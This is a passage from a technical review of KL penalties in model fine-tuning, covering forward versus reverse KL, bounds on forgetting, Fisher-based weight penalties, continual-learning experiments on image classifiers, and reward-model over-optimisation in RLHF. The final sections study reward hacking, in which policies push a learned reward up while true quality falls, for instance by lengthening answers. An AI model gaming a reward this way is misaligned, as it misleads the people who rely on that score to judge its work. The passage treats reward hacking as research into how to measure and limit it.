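As β shrinks, A disappears exponentially fast under the reverse penalty but only roughly in proportion to β under the forward one. Cutting A to 1% requires a β of about 0.18 with the reverse penalty and 0.014 with the forward one. The forward penalty still does not guarantee variety, because its optimum also concentrates on the best-rewarded strategy once β is small enough, as *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves.

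Part of this difference is only a matter of scale. With two reward levels, as in this example, both formulas multiply the probabilities of all rewarded responses by one factor and those of all unrewarded responses by another. The two directions therefore give the same policy when their expected rewards are equal, as with the forward penalty at β = 0.25 and the reverse penalty at β = 0.40. With three or more reward levels, the policies can differ even at equal expected reward.

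The forward penalty also lacks the reverse penalty's protection against responses to which the reference gives zero probability. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) notes that the reverse KL is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to something the reference rules out. The forward KL has no term for such responses, so, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, a policy with a forward penalty can adopt one if its reward is high enough.

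A separate debate concerns the KL to the optimum π*, not to the reference. By the last step of the proof, maximising penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL, KL(π || π*). Supervised fine-tuning on responses drawn from π* instead minimises the forward KL, KL(π* || π). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual expectation that reinforcement learning should forget more than supervised fine-tuning, because reverse KL lets a model produce only one cluster of good responses.

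Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested that expectation in a simulation where two bell curves stood for an old task and a new one, and measured how much the policy overlapped with each. When the policy was a single bell curve, gaining 0.9 of overlap with the new task reduced overlap with the old task by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as expected. When the policy had two bell curves, the same gain came with a loss of 0.12 under forward KL and almost none under reverse KL, which moved one of the policy's curves to the new task and left the other in place. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the two-curve policy.

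GX-Chen and colleagues add that a sufficiently flexible model can reach the same optimum by minimising either direction of the KL divergence. How much a model forgets therefore depends on what it can represent, where it starts and when training stops, as well as on the direction of the KL.

### A bound on forgetting

The closed-form optimum applies only to prompts in the training set. The objective includes neither the reward nor the penalty for any other prompt, so its value is the same whether the policy keeps or loses an old skill on those prompts.

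Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that does cover old tasks. It applies to a model that learned an old task and then trained on a new one. Let B be the range of the old task's reward, H the maximum number of tokens in a response, and D the average KL(old || new) per token. The average for D runs over prompts from the old task and partial responses written by the old model. Then

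change in average old-task reward ≤ B × √( H × D / 2 )

The proof has four steps:

1. On any one prompt, the average reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance between the two models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this distance to the square root of half the KL between the two response distributions.
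3. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the limit also holds for the average over prompts.
4. The KL over a whole response is the sum of the expected KLs at each token, which gives H × D.

Suppose the old task scores answers as right or wrong, so B is 1, and responses have 100 tokens. If D is 0.0002 nats, the total KL is 0.02 nats and accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. At a total of 2 nats, the bound allows a change of 100 points, the full range of accuracy. RLHF runs often reach several nats on their training prompts, and the same drift on old-task prompts would make the bound uninformative.

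A large KL does not imply forgetting either, because the new model may have changed its wording on the old task without changing the quality of its answers.

This argument depends on the prompts used to measure the KL more than on its direction. Total variation distance is symmetric, so the reverse KL would give a similar bound if it were measured on old-task prompts. Luo and colleagues point out that GRPO measures its KL on prompts from the current task, which can stand in for the old ones only if the two sets are similar enough.

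The penalty's guarantee for an old task depends on how common that task's prompts are among the penalty inputs. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in the old task as among the penalty inputs, then the average KL on the old task is at most c times the average KL on the penalty inputs, provided both averages use the same KL direction. If an old skill's prompts are a tenth as common among the penalty inputs as in the old data, c is 10, and a small measured KL still limits the damage. If those prompts never appear among the penalty inputs, no finite c exists and the penalty gives no guarantee.

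### When forgetting equals the KL

With cross-entropy as the measure of loss, the bound becomes an equality under one further condition. For a given input, let t be the true probabilities of the labels, p the old model's probabilities and q the new model's. The old model's loss is −Σ tᵢ log pᵢ and the new model's is −Σ tᵢ log qᵢ, so the loss rises by

Σ tᵢ log( pᵢ / qᵢ )

If the old model has converged, meaning that p = t, the rise is Σ pᵢ log( pᵢ / qᵢ ), which is KL(old || new). Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, proves this identity as part of a more general result. On a converged task, forgetting equals the expected forward KL on that task's inputs, regardless of the network's architecture or later training.

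Learning without Forgetting thus penalises the right quantity, apart from softening the probabilities, but computes it on the new task's images instead of the old task's. The usual RLHF penalty differs from the identity in both the direction of the KL and the inputs on which it is computed.

Convergence requires the old model to predict the true probabilities for every input, so high accuracy is not enough. Suppose the true probabilities of two labels are 0.8 and 0.2, but the old model overconfidently predicted 0.9 and 0.1. If later training moves the model to 0.8 and 0.2, the KL from the old model is 0.037 nats, but the loss falls by 0.044. An output penalty would penalize this improvement, since it applies to any change from the old model's predictions, whether or not they were right.

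Störk measured this effect on two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, trained on four text domains in turn. Loss on held-out text from the earlier domains rose by 0.16 nats per token for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one. The KL was 0.14 to 0.23 nats per token higher than the rise in loss, so it considerably overestimated the forgetting. According to Störk, the old models, each trained on a single domain, had converged on their training text but not on the held-out text.

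The identity also concerns loss rather than accuracy. A classifier that becomes less certain about every old image has forgotten by this measure, even if its top label for each image stays correct.

### A linear example

The effect of the choice of inputs is easiest to see in a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task has one input, (0, 1), which the model already gets right. The new task has one input, (1, 1), whose target is 1 higher than the model's current output. Both tasks use half the squared error as their loss.

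Gradient descent on the new input changes both weights equally, because both components of the input are 1. It stops at a weight change of (0.5, 0.5), which raises the new output by the required 1 but also raises the old output by 0.5.

A penalty of λ/2 times the squared change in the output for the new input opposes the pull toward the target, so training stops when the output has risen by 1/(1 + λ). The gradients of the two terms lie along the same line in weight space, so the weights still change equally.

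If the penalty instead applies to the old input, changing w₂ raises it but changing w₁ does not. The weight change (1, 0) meets the new target exactly and leaves the old output unchanged, so both terms are zero.

| Penalty | Weight change | Rise in new output | Rise in old output | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| On the new input, λ = 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
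| On the new input, λ = 9 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| On the old input, any λ above 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A stronger penalty on the new input reduces forgetting, but only by reducing learning in the same proportion. Stopping training early would give the same results. With the penalty on the old input, the model learns everything without forgetting anything, and the penalty's strength affects only how fast the model does so.

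This works because, by Störk's theorem for linear models, a weight change can harm the old task only through its component in the span of the old inputs. Here, the old input has a zero in its first position, so changing w₁ doesn't affect the old output. If the old task had also included the input (1, 1), with its original output as the target, the two tasks would have required different outputs for the same input, and no penalty could have made the model satisfy both.

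In one respect, the example makes penalising new inputs look weaker than it is. Because the example has a single output, the penalty opposes only changes that the new task requires. A language model has many possible responses to each prompt, so a penalty on new prompts can also suppress changes that are not needed to raise the reward, such as a shift between two equally good responses. This could reduce forgetting without slowing learning.

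Learning without Forgetting also avoids the direct conflict, because it penalises changes in the old labels' outputs and the new labels have separate outputs. But keeping the old outputs fixed on new inputs does not guarantee that they stay fixed on old inputs. In the linear model, the weight change (1, −1) leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged and lowers the output for (0, 1) by 1.

### From an output penalty to a weight penalty

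Since the old inputs are often unavailable later, Luo and colleagues approximate the KL on those inputs with a function of the weights alone. Let θ₀ be the old weights, θ the new ones and K(θ) the average KL(old || new) on the old task. At θ₀ both the KL and its slope are zero, so for small weight changes what remains is the curvature:

K(θ) ≈ ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀)

F is the Fisher information matrix. To calculate it, one samples outputs from the old model on old-task inputs, takes the gradient of each output's log-probability with respect to the weights, and averages the pairwise products of the gradient's entries. A weight's diagonal entry in F is large if small changes to that weight strongly affect the old model's output probabilities.

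For a network with many weights, the full matrix is too large to store. Keeping only its diagonal gives

K(θ) ≈ ½ Σₖ Fₖₖ (θₖ − θ₀ₖ)²

This has the same form as elastic weight consolidation. Luo and colleagues note that elastic weight consolidation estimates F from fixed pairs of inputs and labels, whereas the expansion requires outputs sampled from the old model.

The reverse KL has the same second-order expansion, so the two directions penalize small departures from the reference about equally. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and gives answer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and answer B otherwise. At θ = 0, A and B are equally likely and F is 0.25.

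| Change in θ | Fisher approximation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

For a small change, all three values agree. For a large change, the approximation is more than three times the reverse KL, so a weight penalty resists the change much more strongly than a reverse KL penalty would.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries introduces a separate error, because it ignores how changes in different weights can cancel. If the old task's only input in the linear model were (1, 1), the weight change (1, −1) would not change the old output. The full matrix would correctly give this change a penalty of zero, but the diagonal version, with the corresponding squared-error curvature, would give it 1.

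The weight penalty has the advantage of needing the old inputs only once. A developer can compute the diagonal of F while the old data is available, then delete the data and keep one number per weight. Elastic weight consolidation therefore approximates the output change on the old task's inputs. Learning without Forgetting and RLHF measure the change directly, but on inputs from the new task.

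## Experiments on image classifiers

Learning without Forgetting compares the old and new networks' outputs only on the new task's images, so it doesn't guarantee that the outputs stay close on the old task's images if the two kinds of image differ. Li and Hoiem measured how well the method works despite this. Later researchers also penalised changes in outputs, but mostly on stored examples from the old tasks.

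### Adding one task to a trained network

Li and Hoiem started from public networks trained on either ImageNet, which has over a million images of 1,000 kinds of object, or Places365, which has about 1.6 million images of 365 kinds of scene. They then added a new task with 5,000 to 6,000 training images, which showed everyday objects (the PASCAL VOC dataset), 200 species of bird, or indoor scenes. They also tried reading handwritten digits as the new task, expecting the method to do badly. Most runs used the eight-layer AlexNet, and a few used the 16-layer VGG network. They ran each experiment three times and reported the average.

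The table gives their results for AlexNet when the old task was ImageNet and the new task was birds.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Bird accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.9 | 57.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| Joint training on both datasets | 55.3 | 56.6 |

The frozen-features method trains a small new classifier on top of the old network and leaves the old network unchanged, so 57.0% is the original ImageNet accuracy. Fine-tuning lowered it by 6.1 points. Learning without Forgetting lowered it by 2.3 points and learned to classify birds at least as well as fine-tuning did. Joint training, which also used the ImageNet images and labels, lowered it by 1.7 points.

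Li and Hoiem tested their method with AlexNet on seven pairs of tasks. It kept 0.9 to 4.6 points more old-task accuracy than fine-tuning on every pair, and its new-task accuracy was higher on four pairs, lower on two and equal on one. They suggest that preserving the old outputs acts as a regulariser, which discourages the network from fitting accidental features of a small dataset. Most of the new-task differences were below one point, so the results are better evidence that the penalty did little harm to new-task accuracy than that it improved it.

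The fine-tuning baseline was strong because it included the warm-up, in which only the new output nodes train at first. Without the warm-up, fine-tuning left ImageNet accuracy at 42.5%, compared with 53.5% for Learning without Forgetting, and both methods reached almost 60% on birds. The penalty therefore preserved 11 points of ImageNet accuracy without the warm-up and 3.8 points with it.

In a simple linear model, a penalty on new-task inputs has the same effect as stopping training early, but real networks behaved differently. When Li and Hoiem fine-tuned a network with a tenth of the usual learning rate in the shared layers, it scored 52.2% on ImageNet and 54.9% on birds, both lower than with Learning without Forgetting.

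They also split the everyday objects and the indoor scenes into three groups each and added one group at a time. Accuracy on old tasks fell more slowly than with fine-tuning but ended lower than with joint training. At each stage they recorded new targets from the latest network, so the penalty also preserved any damage from earlier stages. In a separate test on tracking objects in video, the method raised the average overlap score from 0.373 to 0.383, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70).

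### Varying λ, and penalising the weights instead

Li and Hoiem varied λ on two pairs of tasks, Places365 followed by everyday objects and ImageNet followed by indoor scenes. A larger λ generally favoured the old task over the new one, but accuracy on both sometimes fell when λ was too large or too small. They suspect that a very large λ acts like too high a learning rate for the old outputs, while a very small one loses the regularising effect that helps the new task. Changing λ therefore trades accuracy on one task for accuracy on the other only over a middle range, and outside that range a different setting can improve both.

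"Learning without Forgetting" also tested a weight penalty in place of the output penalty on the same two pairs. The penalty was ½λ times the sum of squared changes in the shared weights, tried at four or five strengths. Its results fell between those of frozen features and fine-tuning, and the output penalty did better. The paper's explanation is that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs. This is the crudest kind of weight penalty because it treats every weight as equally important. Elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters, did better against output penalties in some later experiments.

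### New images unlike the old ones

The next table shows how many points of old-task accuracy each method lost with AlexNet, measured from the accuracy of the original network.

| Old task, then new task | Fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, birds | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
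| ImageNet, handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Places365, birds | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

When the new images were photographs, the penalty prevented at least half of the accuracy loss from fine-tuning. With handwritten digits it prevented only about a quarter, and ImageNet accuracy ended at 49.8%, compared with 57.0% for joint training. Joint training learned the digits with almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks. Learning without Forgetting lacked images similar enough to ImageNet's to replace them. The old network's outputs for a handwritten 7 contain little information about how it tells dogs from lorries, so preserving them protects little of that ability.

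Adding birds to Places365 was a milder failure. Even joint training lost 1.5 points, so part of the drop came from a conflict between the tasks. Li and Hoiem attribute the rest to the large difference between bird photographs and scene photographs. The penalty also slightly reduced accuracy on birds, to 34.8% from 35.8% with fine-tuning.

Learning without Forgetting trailed joint training by much more on VGG than on AlexNet. After VGG learned birds, ImageNet accuracy was 60.6% with Learning without Forgetting and 68.6% with joint training, a gap of 8 points, compared with 0.6 on AlexNet. After indoor scenes, the VGG gap was 4.1 points. Li and Hoiem suggest that joint training benefits more from a network with greater representational power. Another possibility is that a larger network has more ways to keep its outputs steady on bird images while changing them on others. Their experiments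 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The contrary result from A-LTM

Experiments with A-LTM, the nearly identical method, test most directly how the choice of images for the penalty matters. In *Active Long Term Memory Networks*, Furlanello, Zhao and colleagues (2016) trained a network to name toy vehicles on a turntable and to identify which of 88 camera positions each photograph came from. They then trained it on ImageNet with a penalty for changing its outputs on the vehicle tasks. One version computed the penalty on the ImageNet images, and another on the original turntable images.

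| Training on ImageNet | Camera-position accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 46 |
| Penalty on ImageNet images | 57 | 40 |
| Penalty on turntable images | 90 | 41 |
| Joint training with the true labels | 84 | 45 |

The original network scored 91% on camera positions. The new network kept almost all of that accuracy when the penalty was applied on old images, although training used the old network's outputs as targets instead of the original labels. It lost about a third of that accuracy when the penalty was applied on new images. In both cases, ImageNet accuracy was 5 or 6 points lower than without a penalty.

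Furlanello and colleagues concluded that a network can fully retain an old task only if it keeps training on the old inputs, either stored or generated by a model. Li and Hoiem replied that their own experiments, which add a smaller task to a well-trained network, have a better practical motivation. They added that fine-tuning did far more damage in Furlanello and colleagues' A-LTM experiments than in their own, due to the choice of tasks and partly to the lack of a warm-up.

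The papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. Turntable photographs of toys differ from ImageNet's varied photographs, and ImageNet's photographs differ from handwritten digits. In both cases, models trained with a penalty on the new images still lost a lot of accuracy on the old task, and training on the old images avoided that loss. When the new images resembled the old ones, as with everyday objects, stored images could add little improvement.

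### Stored images with recorded outputs

If developers can keep even a few old images, they can apply the penalty to those. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, proposed a simple way to do so, called dark experience replay. During training, the method keeps a fixed-size memory of images together with the network's scores for them before softmax. A sampling rule gives every image seen so far the same chance of being in the memory. Each training step draws a batch from the memory and minimises

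loss = new-task loss + α × average squared difference between recorded and current scores

where α is the penalty strength. Buzzega and colleagues derive this from the forward KL on old-task inputs, the same quantity that equals forgetting when the old model has converged. They match scores because softmax discards some information. The recorded scores come from many moments in training, so the penalty has a series of past networks as its reference instead of a single frozen one.

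They tested the method on two sequences of tasks, starting from untrained networks. One divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, into five tasks of two classes. The other divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks of 20. In the easier version, the network is told which task an image belongs to and chooses only among that task's classes. In the harder version, it isn't told the task and must choose among all the classes. The table gives the average accuracy after the last task, in per cent.

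| Method | CIFAR-10, task unknown | Tiny ImageNet, task unknown | Tiny ImageNet, task known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 19.6 | 7.9 | 18.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (online version) | 19.5 | 7.6 | 19.2 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 19.6 | 8.5 | 15.9 |
| Replay of 200 images with labels | 44.8 | 8.5 | 38.2 |
| Dark experience replay, 200 images | 61.9 | 11.9 | 40.2 |
| Dark experience replay, 5,120 images | 83.8 | 36.7 | 69.5 |
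| Joint training | 92.2 | 60.0 | 82.0 |

On CIFAR-10, when the network was not told which task an image came from, Learning without Forgetting scored 19.6%, no better than using no remedy for forgetting. A network that always answers with one of the last two classes it learned can score at most 20%, so this network seems to have stopped giving any earlier answer. Storing 200 images and the network's output scores for them raised accuracy by more than 42 points.

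A penalty on new-task images cannot easily prevent this failure. Suppose a network learns cats and dogs, then cars and trucks. During the second task, every image shows a car or a truck, so the network can reduce its loss by raising those two scores on all images. The penalty only keeps the relative scores for cat and dog steady. No training image shows a cat, so the network is never corrected for labeling a cat as a car. Stored cat images provide that correction, and even replaying stored images with ordinary labels helped considerably on CIFAR-10. Using the recorded scores instead of the labels added another 17 points, because the scores also contain information about how similar the classes are.

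Storing old images and recorded outputs is not always enough to prevent forgetting. Buzzega and colleagues also tested the method of Benjamin and colleagues, which stores old examples but records the network's outputs only at the end of each task. On CIFAR-10 with the task unknown, its accuracy was 30.9% with 200 stored images and 19.7% with 5,120. They found that small changes to the weights of a network trained this way raised the loss sharply, and they suggest that this may explain the failure with the larger memory.

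### Choosing which examples to keep

When the memory is very small, the choice of examples matters. In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020) keep the examples on which the loss curves most sharply as the output changes. For a task with two classes, this curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the method keeps images close to the boundary between classes, where a small change in the network could change the predicted class.

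The penalty compares old and new predicted probabilities on the stored examples. It weights the differences by the inverse of a matrix instead of simply summing their squares. The matrix estimates how uncertain the old network was about each example and how strongly the outputs on different examples move together. The penalty therefore allows more movement where the old network was uncertain and avoids treating closely related examples as independent evidence.

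Pan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 followed by five tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With ten stored examples, average accuracy was 70% when the method chose them and 45% when they were chosen at random. The advantage shrank with more stored examples. The weighting matrix made little difference in this test, but on a sequence of ten digit tasks that each shuffled the pixels differently, it raised accuracy from 87.9% to 94.6% with 200 random examples.

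The main comparisons are with weight penalties and random examples rather than with a penalty on new-task images. On the shuffled digits, the full method scored 94.9%, compared with 84% for elastic weight consolidation and 93% for an improved form of variational continual learning, which is also weight-based. On a sequence of five tasks that each used two of the ten digits, the method scored 99.0% and elastic weight consolidation 63.1%, but another weight penalty, synaptic intelligence, reached 98.9%. The advantage over weight penalties therefore depends heavily on which weight penalty is used for comparison.

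The earlier *Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues, 2019) gives the weights of the network's last layer a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. This turns the network into a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. After each task, the method summarizes the task by saving a few inputs and the distribution of the outputs at those inputs. Later training adds a penalty for each earlier task, KL(saved distribution || distribution under the current features).

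This penalty acts on the features that the shared layers produce, and requires those features to remain able to generate the old outputs. Pan and colleagues criticise it for not pulling the average predictions directly towards their earlier values. In their comparison, the method scored 94.3% on the shuffled digits with carefully selected inputs and 94.2% with randomly chosen ones. On the pairs of digits, the scores were 97.8% and 97.1%. Careful selection therefore helped much less here than it did with ten examples on CIFAR.

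Both methods still leave most of the old data out of their summaries. In *Function-Space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024) instead add up a contribution from every training example at each saved input, weighted by how closely the network relates the example to that input. The memory stays small but reflects the whole dataset.

### The 2021 defence of the original method

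By 2021, many papers used Learning without Forgetting as a weak baseline, and the common view was that it failed on long sequences of tasks. Oren and Wolf (2021), in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, argued that it failed because of how other researchers had set it up. In their own experiments, they kept λ at 1 and the temperature at 2, dropped the warm-up and the weight decay, and tried different networks. Their longest sequence divided Tiny ImageNet into 40 tasks of five classes, with the task known at test time.

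| Set-up | Average accuracy (%) | Average change on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-like network with dropout | 25.0 | −50.5 |
| Same network without dropout | 66.9 | −2.8 |
| Wide residual network | 72.6 | −4.5 |
| Wide residual network, varied images | 78.6 | −2.1 |
| Joint training, same network and images | 86.7 | +2.2 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, accounted for most of the difference. Oren and Wolf argue that with dropout, the penalty acts on a random part of the network at each step, regardless of which parts matter to the old tasks. Li and Hoiem had also used dropout in some layers and saw no such collapse, but they mostly added a single task to a network that was already well trained.

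The training software made the varied images by shifting, flipping or recolouring the originals at random. These images improved both accuracy and retention, and on five tasks from CIFAR-100 they cut the average accuracy lost on earlier tasks from 2.0 points to 0.2. Oren and Wolf had predicted this, reasoning that variation could narrow the gap between one task's images and another's, which would make the new images better inputs for the penalty without the need to store anything. However, their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the same variation also reduces overfitting.

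The choice of network can change whether an output penalty or a weight penalty scores higher. On the 40 tasks, using the AlexNet-like network with dropout, elastic weight consolidation (a weight penalty) scored 63.3% and Learning without Forgetting (an output penalty) scored 25.0%. Without dropout, Learning without Forgetting scored higher than 63.3%. Elastic weight consolidation did poorly on the wide residual network, and even with varied images its best result on the 40 tasks was 63.8%, about 15 points below the best result for Learning without Forgetting.

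The defence covers only part of the earlier criticism. Oren and Wolf left out methods that store old data, and because their test always revealed the task, it did not examine the failure to tell tasks apart. Their results are also hard to reconcile with those of Buzzega and colleagues, who measured 15.9% for Learning without Forgetting on Tiny ImageNet with the task known. Part of the difference is that guessing scores 5% with 20 classes per task and 20% with five. Dropout and a lack of image variation are unlikely to explain the rest, since Buzzega and colleagues used a residual network and randomly cropped and flipped the images. However, they chose each method's settings by its average over both versions of the test, which may have lowered Learning without Forgetting's score when the task was known, though neither paper tests this.

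### Where the method stands in 2026

In a 2026 experiment, Hess and colleagues tested Learning without Forgetting with nearly ideal inputs for its penalty. They divided a 100-class subset of ImageNet at random into four equal parts and trained a network on one part after another. Because the split was random, the new images represented the old ones well. To measure the quality of the network's features, they froze the network after training on the last part and trained a new final layer on all the data.

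| Training method | Accuracy after the fourth part (%) |
|---|---|
| One part after another, no remedy | 78.3 |
| Replay, keeping about 3% of old images | 79.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 79.9 |
| Replay, keeping about 15% | 80.6 |
| Combined features of networks saved after each part | 80.6 |
| Replay, keeping about 30% | 81.3 |
| Training on all parts seen so far | 82.8 |

The combination of saved networks keeps everything each of them learned, so its 2.3-point lead over training with no remedy is an estimate of how much forgetting lowers performance. Learning without Forgetting recovered 1.7 of those points, about as much as a small replay memory did, without storing any old images. Under favourable conditions, then, a penalty computed on new inputs prevents most of the forgetting.

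The combination of saved networks still finished 2.8 points below training on all the parts together. Hess and colleagues attribute most of that gap to features that a network learns only when it trains on old and new data together. The old network never learned those features, so matching its outputs cannot supply them. Building the combination from networks trained with Learning without Forgetting did not improve it. Storing about 30% of the old images gave better results than the combination, but still fell 1.5 points short of training on everything.

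## Experiments on penalty strength in preference fine-tuning

In RLHF, the KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, might keep the reward model reliable, since that model was trained on responses much like the reference model's and may score other kinds inaccurately. The penalty might also preserve abilities that the reward does not measure, such as translation in a model trained to follow customers' instructions. Researchers test the first effect by comparing the learned reward with a better measure of quality as the policy moves away from the reference model. They test the second by running the policy on benchmarks unlike the training prompts.

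### Early measurements of reward against KL

Ziegler and colleagues first trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and defined its score for positive sentiment as the true reward for a language model with 124 million parameters. Because they knew the true reward, they could calculate the highest reward possible at each KL and compare it with what PPO achieved. A larger KL gave a higher reward but less natural text. Over-optimisation could not appear in this test because the model was trained on the true reward itself.

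Their summarisation experiments gave indirect evidence that drift makes a reward model less reliable. They trained one policy with a reward model that had seen only the original model's summaries. They trained a second policy while collecting human ratings of its new summaries and retraining the reward model on them. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the second policy 71% of the time. On the simpler task of writing with positive sentiment, updating the reward model made no difference.

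Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model at a range of β values, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. A small amount of optimisation improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, the policies moved further from the starting model and their summaries became worse, even though the reward model predicted that they would be better. At the weakest penalties, predicted quality was negatively correlated with human preference.

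### A formula for over-optimisation

Human comparisons are too expensive to repeat for hundreds of policies, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. They shifted and scaled this score so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the scores had a variance of 1.

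The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the learned reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, this formula fitted the gold score in reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the penalty strength.) The slope of the curve is a − b − b ln d, so the score peaks where ln d = a/b − 1, at a value of b × d. The score returns to zero where ln d = a/b. At that point d is e times its value at the peak, so the KL is e² (about 7.4) times as large.

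The next table uses a = 1 and b = 0.5, which are illustrative values.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6.00 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

The policy reaches at least 90% of the best score between 4 and 16 nats. By 55 nats it has lost the whole improvement, although its learned reward is higher than ever.

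Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their data and did not derive it from a theory. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The formula for best-of-n sampling was d (a − b d). They chose it using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to about 10 nats.

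Random noise in the reward cannot explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. Choosing responses with a high learned reward then selects equally for quality and for noise, so true quality still rises, but half as much as the learned reward. True quality can fall only if the errors change as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on responses where the longer ones were always better. A policy trained against it keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

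Methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge model responses against human-written ones and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the win rates. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL. Correcting for response length changed the win rates available at each KL but did not stop them from falling.

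### Is the penalty only a way of stopping early?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of several strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, but stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL gave the same gold score.

The penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL. This is expected, because the optimal penalised policy has the highest learned reward of any policy with the same KL. But the objective contains no term for true quality, and in these runs the extra learned reward brought no measurable improvement in true quality.

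Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each step also slows the policy's drift, so the policy was still constrained in their runs with β = 0.

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final responses against reference answers. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

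| Training | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped runs early based on the win rate during training. The KL penalty still raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points, which suggests that it does more than provide another way to stop early. Part of the gain may come from the search for the best β, which gave the penalised method more attempts. The training algorithm may matter too. The researchers used a variant of GRPO with one update per batch, which has no equivalent of PPO's limit on each step, so the KL penalty may have provided a limit that PPO already supplied in the earlier study.

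### How the best KL depends on the reward model

A sweep over β with one reward model finds the peak for that reward model only. In the illustrative curve, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and raises the best score from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that b fell smoothly as reward models grew, while a stayed nearly constant. A developer who keeps the old β after switching to a larger reward model may therefore miss much of the available improvement, and one who switches to a smaller reward model may go well past the peak.

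The size of the policy mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, although the larger policy improved less because it started from a higher score.

Reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. A policy can change its wording without affecting the learned or the true reward, and those changes still count towards the KL. A limit of 10 nats therefore restricts reinforcement learning more than best-of-n sampling.

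The amount of preference data also moves the peak. Gao and colleagues saw almost no benefit from reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped, but they found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt and K the KL limit, then no policy can improve its average reward by more than

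σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

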